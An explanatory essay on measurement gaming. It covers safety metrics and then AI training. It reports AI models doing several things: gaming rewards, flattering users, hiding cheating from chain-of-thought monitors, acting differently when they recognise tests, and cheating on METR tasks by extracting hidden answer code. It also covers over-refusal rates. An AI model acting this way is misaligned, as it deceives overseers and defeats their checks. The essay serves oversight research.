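Strong incentives are most defensible when independent people can count the harm, events are frequent enough for random variation to average out, and the metric covers most of what matters. They are also easier to justify when managers have ignored the harm for years. Muller's approach is better when the count depends on voluntary reports, serious events are rare, or staff already work hard at prevention. It still requires audits, because carelessness can make a number wrong even when nobody's pay depends on it.

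An organisation can also take a middle course and use the number to decide where to send inspectors but not whom to pay. Managers would still have some reason to hide harm, because inspections are unwelcome, but less than if their jobs were at stake.

### How to write a measurement plan

The order of the steps below matters, because a baseline is much harder to get after people know which decisions will depend on the number. The examples are for a company that runs ten warehouses and wants to reduce injuries.

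1. **Define the harm before choosing the number.** The company might care most about deaths and permanent injuries from forklifts and falls, which the recordable injury rate hardly reflects.
2. **Write down the recording chain.** Name who notices, reports, records, classifies and publishes each event, and what each of them gains or loses from a low count. If a warehouse manager classifies injuries and receives a bonus for having few, change one of these.
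3. **List every feedback channel and how much it carries.** Include near-miss reports, clinic visits, insurance claims and complaints to the union. Record a year of figures for each, so that a later fall is visible.
4. **Measure the baseline before announcing any reward.** Have an outsider reread a random sample of records and survey workers anonymously about injuries they didn't report.
5. **Choose the headline metric and its partner.** Write down which movements in the two would suggest gaming. Decide how to treat missing data, and what unusually good result will trigger an inspection instead of a prize.
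6. **Fund the audit and protect the people who report.** Put the audit budget outside the control of anyone the metric judges. Let the auditor choose the dates, return faulty records and publish the findings. State in writing which mistakes workers can report without punishment and which they can't.
7. **Start with small consequences.** Try the scheme at three of the ten warehouses, and raise the stakes only if the audit finds that recording has stayed at least as complete as it was at the baseline.
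8. **Close no channel without a replacement.** If a new app is to replace the telephone hotline, run both for several months and compare what they catch. Somebody whose results don't depend on the headline metric should approve the closure. If the money runs out, suspend the bonus before the audit.
9. **Set a date to reconsider.** Agree beforehand what would end the scheme, such as a second audit in which a quarter of injuries are missing from the records. It is much harder to agree on this after managers have begun to rely on the bonus.

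## What happens when AI models are trained on safety signals

When developers train an AI model on a safety score, the training adjusts the model until it scores well, by whatever means happen to work. Nobody chooses those means, whereas people decide how to earn a bonus for fewer accidents.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Then the cycle repeats with another prompt. The grader may be a person, a program that checks whether code runs, or another AI model.

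Training makes any behaviour that raises the score more common, even if the developers never meant to reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the well-known example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. In training, this earned the same score as looking for the coin would have.

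A signal used in training stops being independent evidence about the trained model. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers in every 1,000, and an automatic check flags 90 of them. Developers then train the model against the check until it flags nothing. If all 90 flagged answers have become harmless, 10 harmful answers remain. If only 50 have become harmless and the other 40 have changed into a kind of harm the check misses, 50 remain. The check can't distinguish these cases, but a second check that played no part in the training and catches 60% of harmful answers of every kind would flag 6 in the first case and 30 in the second.

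Both outcomes are better than 100 harmful answers, so training on the check did some good, but the developers can no longer use the check to find out how much.

### Over-optimising a reward model

The grader is often a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then optimises the predicted preference instead of the real one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the two diverge.

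"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then trained a language model to score well on a proxy. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell.

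For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model. The divergence is the average, over answers written by the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

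The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| Distance (d) | KL divergence (d²) | Gain in gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |

In this formula, the gain always peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it falls to zero. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains peaked at a greater distance and a higher value. Reducing β to 0.3 in the example moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises the gain there to 3.1.

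Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one did. Developers often restrain training by penalising KL divergence from the starting model. In these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. They also note that simple random error in the proxy (regressional Goodhart) would have slowed the gains without reversing them, so something else must have caused the fall.

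These experiments used GPT-3 models, and no person judged the answers, so the fitted constants are mostly of historical interest. The shape of the curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits results from methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

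More human comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If log M is the smaller of the two, letting the model move further gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. If K is smaller, the developers have comparisons they aren't using. Taking the formula literally, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about 35%. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model. That is an excellent fit, but it is still a fit to another model's preferences and not to people's.

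Over-optimisation is common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a few exits, on rewards that differed from the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward eventually fell as optimisation increased.

Their explanation is geometric. Suppose people value an answer at its helpfulness minus half its flattery, but the proxy adds the two together. Suppose also that twice an answer's helpfulness plus its flattery can't exceed 3. Training from zero raises both equally until each reaches 1, where the proxy is 2 and the true value is 0.5. The answer is now at the limit, so training can only raise the proxy further by giving up one unit of helpfulness for every two units of flattery it adds. It ends with no helpfulness and 3 units of flattery, which gives a proxy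 of 3 and a true value of −1.5.

Training should stop before further optimisation of the proxy lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that an early-stopping rule prevents this drop, but the rule requires a bound on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, and nobody knows that bound for human preferences. A developer can instead collect fresh human ratings during training, keep them out of the reward, and stop when the ratings no longer improve.

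### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how its model became sycophantic. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Each of the changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

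Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't call the problem sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to win it, whether by helping people or by flattering them. The testers' impressions had played no part in the training, which was a good reason to give them more weight despite their vagueness.

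This is one case, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not show how much the ratings contributed or report how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine. If that happens before most releases, letting unease block a launch would stop most releases unnecessarily.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see from ordinary use that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It then committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good. This should give its testers something like the authority that Washington's police reviewers lost when their unit closed.

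### Reasoning text as a feedback channel

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought gives useful feedback to a person or another model reading it, because a model about to cheat on a task will often write that it intends to.

OpenAI researchers argued for monitoring models' chains of thought in *CoT Monitoring* in 2025. As they scaled up reinforcement learning, their agents found more complex ways to earn reward without doing the task properly, and these became harder to detect. The only general remedy had been for people to check for unintended behaviour by hand, and they were unlikely to keep up.

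Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating can remove the mentions without stopping the cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task scores 0.5 on average, a successful cheat scores 1, and the penalty for writing about cheating is 0.8. A successful cheat that the model plans in writing now scores only 0.2, less than an honest attempt, but one that it doesn't mention still scores 1. Losing the mentions while the cheating continues is the worst kind of channel loss, because the reasoning then looks clean. If graders can detect the cheating from the model's actions, they can penalise that and leave the reasoning alone.

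Developers therefore try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. OpenAI recommended this in reinforcement learning guidelines published on 29 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines still recommend that graders penalise models for exploiting their training environments. They also recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and monitoring training live.

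OpenAI presents these practices as steps towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, and OpenAI concedes that making them as rigorous for AI is difficult. By November it had introduced safety cases into its own process and was evaluating, during training as well as before release, how readable its models' reasoning was, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

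### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Keeping a model's reasoning away from graders has proved harder than it sounds. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research collected several failures at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. For Opus 4, an older model, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to keep reasoning out of training.

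Redwood Research thinks somebody reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of the inputs contained reasoning, the chance of drawing none in 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. About 99 out of 100 such inspections would have missed the smaller error. By the rule of three, ruling out an error that rare takes around 30,000 clean inputs. An easier test is to change the reasoning, leave the rest of the episode alone and see whether the score changes.

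Redwood acknowledged that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reasoning text, so protecting that text was not a top priority. Redwood contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which seemed to have kept its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later built a system to detect when graders see a model's reasoning, scanned its earlier training runs and found that some of its graders had seen it too.

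OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the evidence. Giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores. A measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. In separate experiments, the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined did not change substantially, even though nearly all of these experiments exposed more samples to grading than the released models' training had.

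Redwood mostly agreed, estimating that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining concern was effects too small for OpenAI's measurements to detect. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. If the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only then, that would be 15 episodes in a million (the review's own figure is ten times too high). Neither measurement would detect so few, but over a very long training run they might be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading suppressed something like this.

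Indirect training pressure may be a bigger threat to the channel than these accidents. Training on final answers can also change the reasoning, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs can inherit its habits. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of this indirect pressure rather than the accidents. Barring graders from seeing the reasoning is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

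### Fewer warnings from a less readable model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was also harder to monitor. It had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there.

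A fall in flags is hard to interpret when monitoring has weakened at the same time. Suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80% of the cases, giving 80 flags. The new model gets 40 flags. If the monitors now catch only 40% of cases, the new model has also misbehaved 100 times.

| Share of the new model's misbehaviour caught | Flags | True cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 50 |
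| 60% | 40 | 67 |
| 40% | 40 | 100 |

The monitors' catch rate would have to halve before the whole improvement disappeared. That seems unlikely, because monitors can read a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade the monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. Astra probably misbehaves less than Sol, but how much less is uncertain.

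OpenAI says that preserving the ability to monitor reasoning is a core goal of its research, and that the results make it important to develop audits that don't depend on reasoning text.

A model's design can also make its reasoning less readable, regardless of what the graders see. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of their computation without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

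### Which signals to keep out of training

If developers kept every safety signal out of training, they would have nothing to train safe behaviour on. One of the best arguments for using these signals comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They taught two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming (pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else) before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

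This training shaped the models' reasoning, so it carried some risk of making that reasoning less reliable as evidence of what the models were doing. A thirtyfold reduction could easily be worth that risk. But some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. OpenAI also says the results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, so the reduction is most convincing where a model's actions alone show that it was honest.

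Training on a signal is easiest to defend when the signal measures the behaviour directly and the developers have another way to check the result. A program that verifies whether an agent stayed within its permissions is a good candidate, as long as the developers keep a different test, written by other people, out of the reward. Reasoning text is a poor candidate because its main value is revealing misbehaviour that other checks miss. Users' ratings fall in between. They contain information about helpfulness, but a developer who trains on them needs another way to detect flattery.

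Developers can also make a held-out test less reliable without training on it, by discarding each version of a model that fails and trying again until one passes. This selection pressure is usually much weaker than training. Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence from picking the best of n answers as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. By analogy, a developer can probably reject a few versions based on a held-out test without making it useless, but would need a new test after hundreds of attempts. It helps to record how often the test has influenced a decision.

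Outsiders can't verify any of this without seeing the training records. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

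## What AI safety test scores show once developers aim at them

Outside assessors can examine training records only with the company's permission, so almost everyone without that access judges a model by its test scores. Developers publish these scores in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Many of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule.

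A score becomes a headline metric once decisions depend on it. Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Governments have also begun to take an interest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government what the models could do before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. Many rankings merge several benchmarks into one score because regulators want clear thresholds and buyers want to compare products, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology points out.

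A developer has more ways to improve its safety test score than a factory manager has to improve an injury rate, because the developer controls the model, the training data and often the test.

### Why refusal rates need a partner

Refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines to answer, is the simplest example. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, but it is useless. Evaluators therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model refuses.

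*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and unsafe answers in 21 models that anyone can download. The table shows results for five of them on one benchmark.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
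| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two-fifths of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of harmful ones. Qwen did well on both kinds of request, so a model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests.

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. That range makes it a little too strong to conclude, as Al Hasan and Biswas do, that a refusal rate provides essentially no information about how a model handles harmful requests. Their AI judges also disagreed substantially about which answers were unsafe, though they agreed closely on over-refusal.

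Anthropic publishes both harmless-response and over-refusal rates for its Claude models. In August 2025, it reported that Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of test requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. The share of harmless requests refused went from 0.05% to 0.08%, a change smaller than the margin of error, so there is little sign that the improvement increased over-refusal.

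Newer models show a clearer tradeoff in cybersecurity. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Developers sometimes accept this tradeoff deliberately. Anthropic says the filters around Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless uses because the model is better at hacking and so needs a wider safety margin.

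Both rates depend on which questions the test includes. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless-response rate of 97.84% for that model and 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs and other controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added, so the two models would have scored about the same on the old test. Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the questions in that category.

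*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models refuse the right requests, using 141 protein-design questions in matched sets of three. Each set applied the same task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a protein from a tightly controlled toxin or pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

They then scored how well each model separated risky requests from benign ones, using a statistic called Youden's J:

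J = share of risky requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model that refuses 95% of risky requests and 90% of benign ones has a J of only 0.05, the difference between the two rates. One that refuses 80% of risky requests and 5% of benign ones refuses less often but has a J of 0.75. The model with the highest J, Grok 4.20, ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

J counts every refusal of a risky request as correct, even though some of these requests could have good uses. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the first step towards an antidote. J also leaves out partial answers, even though half of the 18 frontier models hedged but still helped with some of the riskiest requests. Harm ratings can also hide how often a model refuses. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that Claude models scored low on harm partly because they often refused, which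 counted as the least harmful kind of answer.

### Test items in the training data

A benchmark becomes less informative if its items get into a model's training data. According to Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that it had accidentally mixed several standard benchmarks into the training set.

Suppose a model handles 70% of harmful requests safely and is tested on 500 of them. If 100 of those leaked into its training data and it learned the right response to each, it will pass those 100 and 70% of the other 400. It will score 76%, although it is no safer on requests it hasn't seen. Comparing its results on public and private test items would reveal the gap.

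Models can also find leaked answers during a test. This happened on BrowseComp, which measures a model's ability to find obscure facts online, but it can also happen in a safety test. Anthropic found 11 BrowseComp problems that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways when several agents worked together. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score nearly four times as much.

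A developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still train for the test's style. If a benchmark consists of blunt one-line requests, training on thousands of similar requests will improve the score without necessarily teaching the model to recognise a harmful plan spread over a long conversation. Rewording the test requests is an easy way to check for this. It also helps to know which tests were built after training. In September 2026 OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model.

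### Choosing which runs to report

A developer can also improve its published score by choosing among test runs. Suppose a model responds safely to 95% of harmful requests, and the developer tests it ten times, each time on a different random sample of 200 such requests. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so the best of the ten will average about 97.4%. Publishing only that run would make the failure rate look roughly half its true size.

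The score also depends on the number of attempts. If a trick for getting round a model's safeguards works 1% of the time, an attacker who tries it 100 times independently has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Two cards can therefore give very different impressions of the same model if one reports results for one attempt per request and the other for 100.

A developer can honestly report its best result if it labels it as the best, as Anthropic does with its highest BrowseComp score, but readers also need to know how many configurations it tried. Many benchmark papers leave out even basic statistics. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

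### How the scoring rule decided GPT-5.6 Sol's result

Even with every run available, someone has to decide what counts as a success. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

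| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Sol's ranking also depends on the scoring rule. The first figure puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last figure would put it far ahead of both.

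The estimates differ so much because testers can count cheating in different ways. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards those four attempts. The tasks are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and well within it under the second.

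Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success rewards a model for finding a bug. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared when it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

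METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. That is reasonable, but it means that counting the problems a model shows would not settle whether it is safe. METR says that finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

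### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. It can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They measured it by how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. A single run can't show how common such rises are. The measure also misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing so, and part of the increase could have come from the model mentioning tests more often rather than recognising them more often.

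Other evidence suggests that the run was not a fluke. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, cite Anthropic's finding that this kind of written awareness rose from 20% to 80% during Sonnet 4.5's training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

A fall in written awareness is harder to interpret. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found written awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have written about them less. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model's written awareness improved on Opus 4.5's, but that further analysis cast doubt on the result. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he reports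 that two measures moved in opposite directions for that model.

Researchers can show a model transcripts and ask which are tests, rather than rely on what it says unprompted. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

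Li and colleagues found smaller differences across 12 models. For a random pair of one test transcript and one real one, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. But models tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini, so a different mix of transcripts could change both these figures and the models' ranking.

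A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily act on that knowledge. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 fairly small open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The drop under grading therefore doesn't show that models behave better in tests. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points, so a model that recognises a test may behave worse, perhaps because it expects no real consequences.

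If awareness of being tested does improve behaviour, a test can badly understate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of test cases, its measured rate will be 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). If it suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, it will misbehave in about 9.6% of them, more than three times the measured rate.

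### Safety scores that follow general ability

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability and found that scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose as general capability did. Even without gaming these benchmarks, a developer could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. The paper recommends designing benchmarks that control for general capability.

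Later evidence is mixed. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal habits stay similar across sizes and generations within a model family, so those habits probably reflect developers' choices more than ability. But Anthropic says Sonnet 5 is less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. More capable models may really be better at following rules, in which case the correlation is no reason to discard the test. They may also be better at recognising tests. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare models of similar ability in settings the models don't recognise as tests.

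### Treating benchmarks as instruments that age

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 were highly saturated, meaning the top models' scores were too close to tell those models apart well. Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. With only 60 benchmarks, that difference could easily be due to chance, so age alone is a poor guide to when a benchmark needs replacing.

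*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* proposes that every major evaluation framework lapse unless somebody periodically shows that it still works. Independent reviewers would look for warning signs, such as a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, or test scores that improve when results in actual use do not. They would also study why tests fail instead of just writing harder ones.

The proposal is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep using a score. But it overstates the case by describing decay as inevitable and test results as direct inputs to training. A benchmark affects training only if the developer trains on it or makes choices based on it, and a private test that developers rarely use could stay useful for years.

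Checking whether a test still works is harder, because it requires good data on harm after release. The same article cites a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release remains underdeveloped. Without data on harm, a reviewer can see that scores have bunched together but can't tell whether they still predict harm.

### Protections for AI tests

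Private items are the most direct protection against contamination. An evaluator can publish a few examples and keep the rest secret, though the developer may still see the questions when the evaluator sends them to the developer's model. Each private set should therefore have a limit on its use and a retirement date. Running the old and new sets together for one or two releases would keep scores comparable over time.

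Drawing tests from real use helps with evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues took earlier ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used its rate of misbehaviour to forecast its behaviour after release. GPT-5.2 was about as likely to suspect a test in these simulations as in real conversations.

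When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where they could be compared with OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 but occurred at a rate of 35.2.

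Simulated use is also a poor way to find rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Developers still need deliberately difficult tests for such cases, but unrealistic tests can exaggerate danger as well as hide it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero.

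A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always make the test less valid. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic setting. It argues that if real users also make the same odd request, the model will be suspicious in real use too, so the test remains representative. Developers can check this by comparing tests with ordinary traffic, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. In its safety tests, the model wrote that it suspected a test at a normal level, except in tests that tried to trick it into breaking its rules.

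Outside evaluators are useful because they may have no reason to want a good score, but their independence depends on the contract. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo is better in this respect because it protects unfavourable findings.

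Outsiders can do some of this work without a contract. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.75. The forecasts were still useful for spotting which problems are common.

Full reporting makes it harder to present only favourable results. Before testing a model, the developer should state which version it will test, how many attempts it will allow and how it will score cheating. Afterwards it should publish every completed run, including failures. Williams and colleagues set a good example by registering their hypotheses beforehand and reporting that one had failed. If the scoring rule is in dispute, it is better to publish the result under each rule, as METR did, than to choose one.

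### What a good score still supports

A good score is evidence about how a particular version of a model handles requests like those in the test, under the tester's conditions. If 1,000 random test requests produce no harmful answers, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.3% for similar requests. A service that receives a million such requests a day could still produce up to 3,000 harmful answers.

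Scores are most useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same test, provided neither version was trained on it and both are about equally likely to recognise it. A bad score is often more informative than a good one, because the developer can investigate the specific failures behind it. OpenAI similarly warns in the revised Astra card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

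OpenAI had already seen this with another model, built to work on tasks for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to write new tests.

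## How to count AI incidents without discouraging reports

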